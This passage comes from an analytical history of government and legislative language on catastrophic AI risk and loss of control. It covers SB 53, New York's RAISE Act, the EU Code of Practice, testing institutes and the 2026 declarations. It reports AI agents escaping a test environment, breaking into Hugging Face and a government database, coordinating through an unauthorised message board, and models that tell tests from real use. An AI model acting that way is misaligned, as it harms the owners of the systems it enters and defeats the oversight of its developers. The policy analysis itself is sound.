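If the yearly chance is *p*, the minister's confidence falls from one half to (1 − *p*)² ÷ (1 + (1 − *p*)²). Two years without a disaster therefore greatly reduce confidence in a warning that disaster is imminent, but barely reduce it if the warning is about a rare event. The British government had called a complete loss of control very unlikely, so its warning belongs near the top of the table or above it.

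For loss of control, even this overstates what the minister has learned, because the fear was mostly about systems that did not yet exist. Residents who expect a flood when the river reaches three metres learn little from dry streets while it is at one metre, but they learn a good deal from the river gauge.

Sceptics can fairly object that this reasoning could be used to defend any warning indefinitely, even one about an alien invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a point that figures like those in the first column are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. People who give a warning should therefore say in advance what they expect to see before the disaster, so that others can check. The 2023 texts did little of this. The Seoul ministers came closest with their plan to define dangerous capabilities and set thresholds, but the Paris summit let that plan drop.

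### How the sceptics' position developed

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some of them took it as a sign that the pair's essay had been right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who reasoned this way might not have understood the thesis.

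In 2026 they were more explicit about the dangers. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's risks abnormal enough to justify keeping some products off the market. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they agreed that AI poses risks of misuse and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be "at real risk" from cyberattacks. They also acknowledged that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adapt.

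They opposed the proposed remedy, restricting the release of models. They argued that restrictions would buy a few months at most, because openly available models follow so closely behind the best ones, and that governments would then need ever harsher controls to get the same effect. They preferred to help defenders find software flaws first and to screen orders for synthetic DNA, measures that would work whether or not an attacker had used AI. They also recalled that the US government had tried to restrict encryption software but later abandoned those attempts, and that encryption became the basis of online banking.

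By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had announced, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a research organisation to study how society adapts to AI. They called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They said they took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and wanted tests to give early warning of it. In their first trials, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. They still thought human and organisational change would set the pace, and they wanted resilience to become central to managing AI's risks, with alignment as one defence among many.

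Most of this was already in the 2025 essay, so it isn't a recantation. But it makes their work hard to cite as support for the claim that the warnings were rightly dropped. They accept that misuse is a danger but dispute what to do about it. They remain sceptical about loss of control and want more measurement. Governments that followed their advice would have talked about catastrophic risk a good deal, mostly in connection with hospitals, laboratories and software repairs.

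### Choosing milder words to be taken seriously

A correction usually comes with an explanation of what was wrong, but governments gave none. No declaration or strategy compared in this history cites a finding that made the 2023 warnings look mistaken, and the closest to an official rebuttal was the French envoy's remark about "science fiction". Some of the people involved may therefore have changed their words for effect rather than to correct a mistake.

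An official who needs money to test whether AI models could help someone make nerve agents must persuade a finance ministry. If colleagues associate "existential risk" with films about killer robots, the official may be more persuasive using the term "national security". In 2023, the organisers of the extinction statement had noticed a similar reluctance to discuss the most severe risks.

Several researchers and critics outside government have questioned whether warnings of catastrophe help AI safety policy. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that tying safety to existential risk may create "resistance to safety measures" among people who doubt the predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say this happened in California, where many scholars opposed the safety bill because its justification convinced only people who already shared its premises. Butterick takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously,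 but he thinks science-fiction scenarios are mainly "a vessel for fear" and do not lead to realistic policy changes.

Officials gave other explanations. Peter Kyle and Ian Hogarth said that the British institute's new name described its existing priorities more accurately. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. None of them said the choice of words was tactical, but officials would be unlikely to announce that they had picked a word to get round their colleagues' prejudices, so we can infer little from their silence. Kyle told the public and Parliament different things, which fits the tactical explanation best, though he may simply have thought the public cared more about crime.

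The clearest recorded example among advocates is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice not to push extreme risks back onto the Indian summit's agenda, although that advice was more about where to raise the risks than how to describe them.

Milder language could succeed only if the work it described survived. The British and American institutes both kept working on weapons and cyberattacks under their new names, which someone who wanted to protect that work could count as a success. Work on loss of control fared worse, because "security" suggests an enemy, and there may be no enemy behind a model that resists being switched off.

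## The case that the concern moved into security work and law

Concern about loss of control persisted in some places. On 29 September 2025, seven months after the Paris summit, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose definition of "catastrophic risk" includes an AI model evading its developer's control.

Laws like this support a generous reading of the softer declarations, in which governments remained concerned about catastrophic risk but addressed it elsewhere. In 2023 governments had little more than statements to offer in response to advanced AI. By the end of 2025 they also had laws, scientific reviews and testing bodies, and the people working on these described the dangers in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration had. Leaders in Paris and New Delhi could talk about investment while other officials worked on catastrophic risk, just as a transport minister can open an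 air show without mentioning crashes because regulations cover safety.

The concern moved only if the newer texts describe the same dangers and come from the institutions that softened their language. If others wrote those texts, they show only that the concern survived elsewhere.

### California puts a number on catastrophe

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds. A risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

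- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

President Biden's 2023 order had described nearly the same dangers, and California's legislators used the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Eight months after President Trump revoked the order, much of its definition became law in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

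Biden's order covered powerful cyberattacks that a model made possible, whoever was in charge, but California's definition is narrower. It includes a model that attacks the power grid on its own, but not one that a criminal directs step by step through the attack, because a person is supervising. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere.

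The thresholds are low by OpenAI's standards. An accident that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under California law but would fall far short of "severe harm" in the company's 2025 framework. Legislators kept the word "catastrophic" but applied it to smaller disasters, so counting its uses in statutes can be as misleading as counting them in declarations.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

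The law also bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the law had applied when OpenAI weakened its promise of independent audits, the company would presumably have had to give a reason, but it could still have weakened the promise.

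Legislators cut some duties from the bill before it became law. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the casualty threshold at 100 people and would have required outside audits from 2030. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 but dropped the audits. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. AI companies similarly cut promises more than warnings from their own policies.

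### The break-in that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" shows how this could happen. Loss of control or theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has come about. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents and have nothing to report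 if they injured nobody and did limited damage.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the break-in, Wiener called the veto a mistake, Pho reports. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it.

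California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He called the company a public nuisance, a centuries-old legal concept, and accused it of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In his complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blames careless testing. Yet he also warned that anything dependent on a computer could be at risk "in a future loss-of-control event". Bonta used the phrase "science fiction" to argue that losing control of AI was a foreseeable result of negligence, which courts know how to handle, whereas the French envoy had used it to dismiss catastrophic risks altogether.

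Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it was never meant to prevent every accident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules by having companies disclose what they know and letting officials check it. Ziosi and her co-authors concede that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a fair defence of SB 53, but a law meant to gather evidence is a poor substitute for the international work on thresholds that governments promised in Seoul.

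### New York and Illinois follow

New York's RAISE Act also ended up with stronger wording but weaker duties. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

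Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

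The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces "critical harm" with California's definition of "catastrophic risk", a stronger term with a lower casualty threshold. But the amendments remove the ban on releasing dangerous models, and the law now mainly requires companies to publish their plans and report incidents. New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a large developer cannot operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and helping to pay for the office that oversees it.

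In 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Loss of control in European and Chinese texts

The European Union is a better example of a concern that moved, because the same institution softened its speeches and tightened its rules. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, for companies that make general-purpose models. Two months later, Ursula von der Leyen gave a State of the Union speech without the extinction warning.

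*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists the four dangers that the Code gives special attention: CBRN attacks, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that follow the Code define tiers of risk by what their models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They also estimate when they might build a model that goes beyond the highest tier. For instance, a company might say that it expects to build a model within two years that can copy itself across the internet, which would give regulators time to prepare.

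A company with a systemic-risk model must comply with the AI Act and can use the voluntary Code to show that it does. If it refuses the Code, it must show compliance some other way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the danger | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Size | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as California | No fixed number |
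| Loss of control | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Varies: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
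| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines due a year later |

An attack like the one on Hugging Face might have been reportable under the EU's five-day rule, which can apply even when no one is hurt.

European officials missed the AI Act's May 2025 deadline for the Code, which arrived in July. That November the Commission proposed a much longer delay to the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It did not propose to delay the duties on systemic risks, such as models escaping control, so companies lobbying against the Act in late 2025 had more success with the high-risk rules.

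China, which had signed neither Seoul text, fits the theory better in its official language than in its law. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, it released a national emergency plan that listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, Zhang and colleagues report. That September, a government standards committee added "prevent loss of control" to the principles in its AI safety framework. But the framework is guidance, and Zhang and colleagues found that China's rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security failures rather than catastrophes.

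### The warning moves to the scientists

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The second edition came out in February 2026. Like the first, it was published shortly before a summit whose declaration did not address catastrophic risk.

The 2025 report divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society. It reported that experts agreed existing systems could not yet cause loss of control but disagreed about future ones. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. On biology, the report cited a test in which experts preferred a model's laboratory plans to those of people with doctorates 72% of the time.

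By 2026 the authors could point to changes in company behaviour. In 2025 several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The authors also warned that some models had begun to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

These reports are some of the best evidence for the theory because they are far more specific than the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm. However, independent experts write them, and they do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that support them. A prime minister can welcome a scientific review that officials helped pay for without having to answer for it in parliament, as he or she might for a signed declaration. TIME reported that the United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to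 back the second.

### What the two institutes tested

The British institute grew from a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. It had about 30 technical staff in spring 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, with a budget of about £66 million a year. The American institute was always much smaller. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year and made the institute partly a regulator, according to LawAI, which researches AI law.

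In late 2024 the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two published reports covered biology, hacking, and skill at software and AI development. Neither included a direct measure of whether a model could escape control, although a model good at AI research could contribute to that danger.

After the renaming, the British institute dropped loss of control from its publicity but published more research on it. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as obtaining computing power and passing identity checks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December reported that models' success rate on tests of this kind had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. The tests measured each skill separately in controlled conditions, and the institute thought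 models still could not combine them undetected in the real world. It also opened a fund of about £15 million, with partners, for research on making AI systems act as people intend.

The American institute, by then called CAISI, moved further towards foreign threats. Its best-known evaluation of 2025 compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese government positions more often. These findings are useful to an agency deciding which software to buy, but the evaluation did not address whether an American model might evade its own developer.

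| Danger | UK institute after renaming | US institute after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tested, with results published | Part of its mission, but not the subject of its main published evaluation |
| Hacking | Tested | Tested |
| Loss of control | Tested, with more published than before | No comparable published test in 2025 |
| Hijacked or biased foreign models | Not a focus | The main subject of its published work |

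The theory is right about Britain, where officials mentioned the danger less but put more resources into addressing it. It is half right about the US government, which kept testing for weapons and cyberattack risks but has published little on loss of control.

### What did not move

The Seoul ministers' plan for shared thresholds was the most concrete of the lost promises, and nothing has replaced it. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code, companies have to define thresholds, but each company sets its own. Suppose one developer stops at a model that can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, and another stops only at a model that can guide a teenager. Both could comply, whereas shared thresholds would have exposed the difference between them.

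The companies did better on their own Seoul pledges, though not well. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The commitments set the Paris summit as the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, including ten of the original 16 signatories. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and China's Zhipu were among those that had not published one.

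Britain's promised law on the most powerful models had not appeared by the end of 2025. In the United States, no federal duty replaced the reporting rules that Trump had revoked, and what California requires is narrower than what many people then expected. In September 2024 Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sorted the emerging duties on developers into four groups and described how each might become stricter. Two of the four have no counterpart in the California law:

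| What developers would tell the government | How Belfield thought the duty might grow | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for a very large training run | Official approval before training | Nothing |
| How they protect model weights | Stricter common standards | A published description |
| Their large data centres | Usage reports and inspections | Nothing |
| Results of safety tests | Regulators decide whether to allow release | Published summaries |

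Belfield also assumed that the summits would coordinate all this every six to twelve months, which was reasonable a few months after the Seoul summit.

Members of Congress tried to fill the gap in federal law in 2026. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that LawAI analysed, would have introduced duties like California's while overriding state AI laws for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and a licensing system for outside inspectors. By September Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, in a bill that would also override state laws, according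 to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

None of these proposals had become law by November, and the only binding American definitions of catastrophic AI risk were still in state laws. This is the theory's greatest weakness in the American case. California's legislators took up the concern about loss of control themselves, not at the White House's initiative, and Trump signed an order in December 2025 to oppose such state laws. Zhang and colleagues note that the order generally cannot override state laws without an act of Congress.

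The timing is also evidence against a planned move. European negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023, and Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. SB 53 and the EU Code came out of the concern that had peaked in 2023, and they arrived late because legislation is slow. They would probably have looked much the same if the Paris statement had repeated the Bletchley declaration in full.

### Whether the lost words had done any work

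Laws could advance without a supportive declaration, but at least one declaration supplied wording for a law. The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" reappears in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, in a list of risks that "international approaches" had identified. European negotiators were finishing the Act just after Bletchley and used wording their governments had already agreed to. A recital is an introductory passage that guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself, but the experts who wrote the Code worked from that list when they chose which risks companies must examine.

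By comparison, climate negotiators weakened a phrase in public at the Glasgow conference in November 2021. The draft agreement called for a "phase-out" of coal power without carbon capture. In the last minutes India, with China's support, had this changed to "phase-down". Alok Sharma, the British minister chairing the talks, apologised to delegates and came close to tears.

It is hard to find an effect of the "phase-down" wording on coal use. The world burned a record amount of coal in each of the next three years, but India and China had planned their power stations around domestic demand, and nobody has shown that "phase-out" would have changed those plans. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024 under a policy adopted before Glasgow. The effect on later diplomacy is easier to trace, as negotiators repeated "phase-down" in Egypt in 2022 and in Dubai in 2023 because it had become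 agreed language.

The AI summits fit this pattern fairly well. No law or test is known to have been cancelled because the Paris statement left out catastrophic risk, yet the next declaration, in New Delhi, left it out too. Unlike the coal negotiators, who had a weaker phrase to build on, negotiators in New Delhi had no recent wording on catastrophic risk and would have had to go back to Seoul or Bletchley to find some.

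American legislators have meanwhile found shared language in California's law. New York copied its definition, and the FRONTIER Act uses the term "catastrophic risk" and a very similar list of safety incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, lists "loss of control" without requiring that anyone be hurt, so a similar federal law might have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Legislatures did not adopt the Seoul ministers' pledge on thresholds in this way, since it contained no definition they could copy.

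## Which explanation fits the return of the language in 2026

In September 2026, seven months after the New Delhi declaration left out the word "risk", governments began warning again that people might lose control of AI. An explanation of why they softened their language should also explain why they hardened it again, so this reversal tests all four explanations.

### What each explanation predicts

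If industry pressure determined the wording, governments should have hardened it only where companies wanted or tolerated stronger language. The US government, which had worked most closely with the leading companies, should also have been among the first to agree once they asked for stronger action.

If the choice of language depended on audiences and coalitions, strong language should have returned in small groups and at meetings about security, but not at large gatherings about investment and development. It could also have returned without any news about AI, because a host had called a different kind of meeting.

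The credibility explanation has two versions. In the first, governments dropped the warnings because they thought them mistaken. We would then expect them to stay quiet until new evidence arrived, cite that evidence, and warn mainly about the dangers it concerned. In the second, governments only chose milder words so that they would be taken seriously, and we would expect the old words to return once they stopped sounding eccentric.

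If the concern had moved into security work and law, leaders had little reason to put it back into declarations. Any who did would probably have drawn on the agencies and tests through which work on it had continued.

It is easy to fit predictions to events that have already happened, so the failures among these deserve more weight than the successes.

### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
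|---|---|
| April | Anthropic decides not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to the public |
| 2 June | Trump signs order 14409, on cyber defence and the voluntary review of new models |
| July to September | Several companies disclose that AI agents broke into outside systems during tests |
| 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission publish "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" |
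| 23 September | The UN Security Council meets to discuss risks from frontier AI |
| 29 September | Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence" and signs a voluntary pact with six companies |
| 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies sign a declaration in Paris that names loss of control |
| 30 November | Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warns of a "dangerous tipping point" |

The break-ins came after the June order, so they cannot explain it. The release of the Mythos model is a better candidate. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported that it had partly inspired an earlier proposed order on AI safety, which Trump backed away from. According to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, the order he signed in June was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. If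 that was the draft he had backed away from, he mostly delayed it rather than rejecting it.

The September texts have a clearer cause, because the leaders named it. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the President of Finland's website, they said they had recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They also cited warnings from scientists and executives.

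More such news came out that week. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes a UN scientific panel's account of the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, who had signed the Call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

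Governments explained why they returned to the subject of catastrophic AI risk in 2026 far better than they had explained why they moved away from it. In 2025, none of them cited a finding that suggested the earlier warnings were wrong.

### Milder words, larger requests

The word "catastrophic" did not return in the Call, the November declaration, the June order or the British government's announcement of Burnham's warning. The leaders who signed the Call wrote of "serious risks to safety and security", whereas the governments at Bletchley had written of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

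But the leaders asked for more than governments did at Bletchley. They wanted companies to test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks, and they wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This revived the idea of thresholds, which had appeared in the Seoul ministers' statement but disappeared in Paris in 2025.

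The leaders called for "mandatory" testing as part of protocols that companies would develop, but did not say who would make it mandatory. They proposed only to "explore" the new institution. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the week's speeches and statements "inspiring" but insufficient. He asked for licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI that improves itself (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

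At least 13 of the first 20 countries to sign the Call had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Eight of these are EU members, and the others are Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. In February they endorsed a text without the word "risk", and in September they signed a text of about 240 words that used it five times. New governments joining the discussion cannot explain that change.

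Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. She had dropped the extinction warning from her annual speech by 2025, so she moved away from the subject and returned to it while holding the same office.

The list also had large gaps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the Call's publication and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Some of these countries were absent without being opposed. France convened the Security Council on the same subject that week, and France, Britain and Japan signed the November declaration.

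### Two declarations from Paris

France hosted meetings that produced declarations on AI in February 2025 and November 2026. Emmanuel Macron was president both times, so comparing the declarations holds the host constant, but little else. The later text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The counts follow the same rules as for the earlier summits.

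| | February 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 790 | 860 |
| Countries signing | 61 | 9 |
| "catastrophic" | 0 | 0 |
| "risk" | 1 | 13 |
| "safety" | 4 | 4 |
| Weapons | Not mentioned | CBRN misuse named |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Named |
| The companies' Seoul commitments | "Noted" | Credited with laying groundwork for cooperation |

The word "safety" appears equally often in the 2025 and 2026 texts, but in 2025 the signatories never used it to announce new work. In 2026 they used it once in the name of the Seoul commitments, and also to promise compliance with "rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities.

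The passage on danger is specific. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for misuse in cyberattacks and CBRN weapons and for risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers committed to building mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use.

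Some of the other promises are softer. Developers promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that already invites a few outside testers could argue that it does not need to do anything new.

Several things changed between the two texts, and each helps a different explanation:

- AI agents had broken into real systems, which gave the French government a reason to take loss of control more seriously.
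- The February event was a large summit meant partly to attract investors, while the November declaration came from talks about safety and security. Strong language would suit the second occasion better even if nobody had changed their mind.
- The group was much smaller. In the simple veto model, with a 2% chance of each signatory blocking a clause, a contentious clause has an 83% chance of surviving among nine governments, against 29% among 61.
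- AI companies were asking for more oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, as did France's own Mistral, whose business may have benefited from the earlier silence.

France's remarks in the Security Council help to separate the first two explanations, since the Council discussed AI in both September 2025 and September 2026. At the earlier meeting, according to the UN's summary, France's delegate hailed AI as "the major technological revolution of our century" and called for its use to promote peace and the common good. A year later the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Council that the development of AI must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He also urged countries to make rules together within the UN, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

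France's emphasis had therefore changed in front of much the same audience. This is modest evidence, because it rests on short summaries of speeches by different people. France also presided over the later meeting and chose its subject. According to the Center on International Cooperation, that meeting was the Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

A smaller group does not explain the timing either. France could have gathered nine willing governments in 2025, but it chose other topics. The break-ins explain why it might have chosen differently in 2026, and the smaller group may explain how the wording survived.

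Mistral's influence is harder to judge. The signatories acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, which is easier when anyone can download the model, but they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models. A company like Mistral could accept both the new warning about its products and the continued defence of its business.

Britain refused to sign in 2025, citing global governance and national security. The November text has more on both, and Britain signed it although the United States did not. This makes Britain's stated reasons for refusing in 2025 more believable and weakens the suspicion that it would sign nothing without the United States. But Burnham became prime minister only in July 2026, so different people made the second decision.

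### Two orders from one administration

Trump's orders of January 2025 and June 2026 allow a cleaner comparison, because the same president signed both and an executive order needs no other country's agreement.

The January order was about American dominance in AI and left out catastrophic risk. The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also begins by praising innovation and rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It then adds that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations".

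He set up a staged review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer can then choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

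Every step is voluntary for the developer, and Trump said the section did not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. He also told officials to set up a clearing house for finding and repairing software flaws, and told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Cameron called the order a "fundamental shift" from a hands-off approach. That fairly describes what the government wanted to do, since it now hoped to examine the most capable models before release, but the language changed much less. The word "safety" does not appear in the order, and "risk" appears only in "insider-risk", which concerns the government's own handling of the models. The order does not mention biological weapons or a model that evades its developer.

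It therefore describes a narrower set of dangers than Biden's 2023 order or Trump's own Action Plan of July 2025, which named CBRN weapons. Officials had never really stopped warning about hacking, and in June 2026 they added a procedure to those warnings.

Other things also changed between January 2025 and June 2026. Models became much better at hacking, and Mythos made this hard to ignore. Trump used the first order to commission a general plan and the second to improve cyber defences. Midterm elections were also approaching. The administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a progression from "clearing barriers in January 2025 to frontier security in 2026", which is consistent with both purposes and doesn't mention a reversal.

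The need to build a coalition cannot explain this pair, because Trump did not need anyone else to sign. Evidence about hacking can explain it. So can the shift of the concern into security work, since he gave the central decision to the NSA. The industry explanation fits the terms of the review, which resemble the "purely voluntary" oversight that OpenAI had requested in March 2025, but it is weaker at explaining why he wanted a review at all.

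CBS News (2026) reported that the administration finished its voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it by 10 September.

### What the United States said at the UN

In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had approvingly described Vance's Paris speech as an attempt to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also told the summit that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

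The break-ins were public by the time Kratsios addressed the Security Council on 23 September. At the same meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI a possible "risk to humanity as a whole" if people manage it poorly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could*). Both wanted governments to set safeguards, and Amodei asked for common standards to test models for misuse and loss of control.

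Kratsios replied that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures to constrain it. He also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported.

In these remarks he disputed the remedy but not the danger. That is a small change from February, when he had presented safety as a subject the world should move on from. But he still did not warn about the danger, and his position on global governance had not changed.

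The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, drew the opposite conclusion from the same executives' statements. He said the executives were warning that governments could not leave it to companies to prevent disaster, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right."

The industry explanation does not easily account for this exchange. Two of the leading American AI companies asked for international safeguards, and their own government refused. A defender of the explanation could answer that the government was listening to other companies, or that the two executives privately wanted something different. The first reply is plausible, since the industry was divided. But if defenders can point to whichever company agreed with the government, the explanation no longer predicts much.

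### The summit with Xi

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington the day after the Council meeting. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a further exchange planned for November. The Center on International Cooperation called the result "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

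Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control". Earlier that month Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow development. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a way to compete, which made aggressive joint action very difficult.

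The phrase "human control" was becoming acceptable to nearly everyone. Xi and the leaders behind the Call used it. According to Shang and Tan, Russia's representative told the Security Council that reducing the risks of AI meant first ensuring human control over it, though he wanted each country to decide how. The phrase may become agreed language, but it is weaker than a warning about loss of control, because a government can promise that AI will stay under human control without admitting that anyone might lose it.

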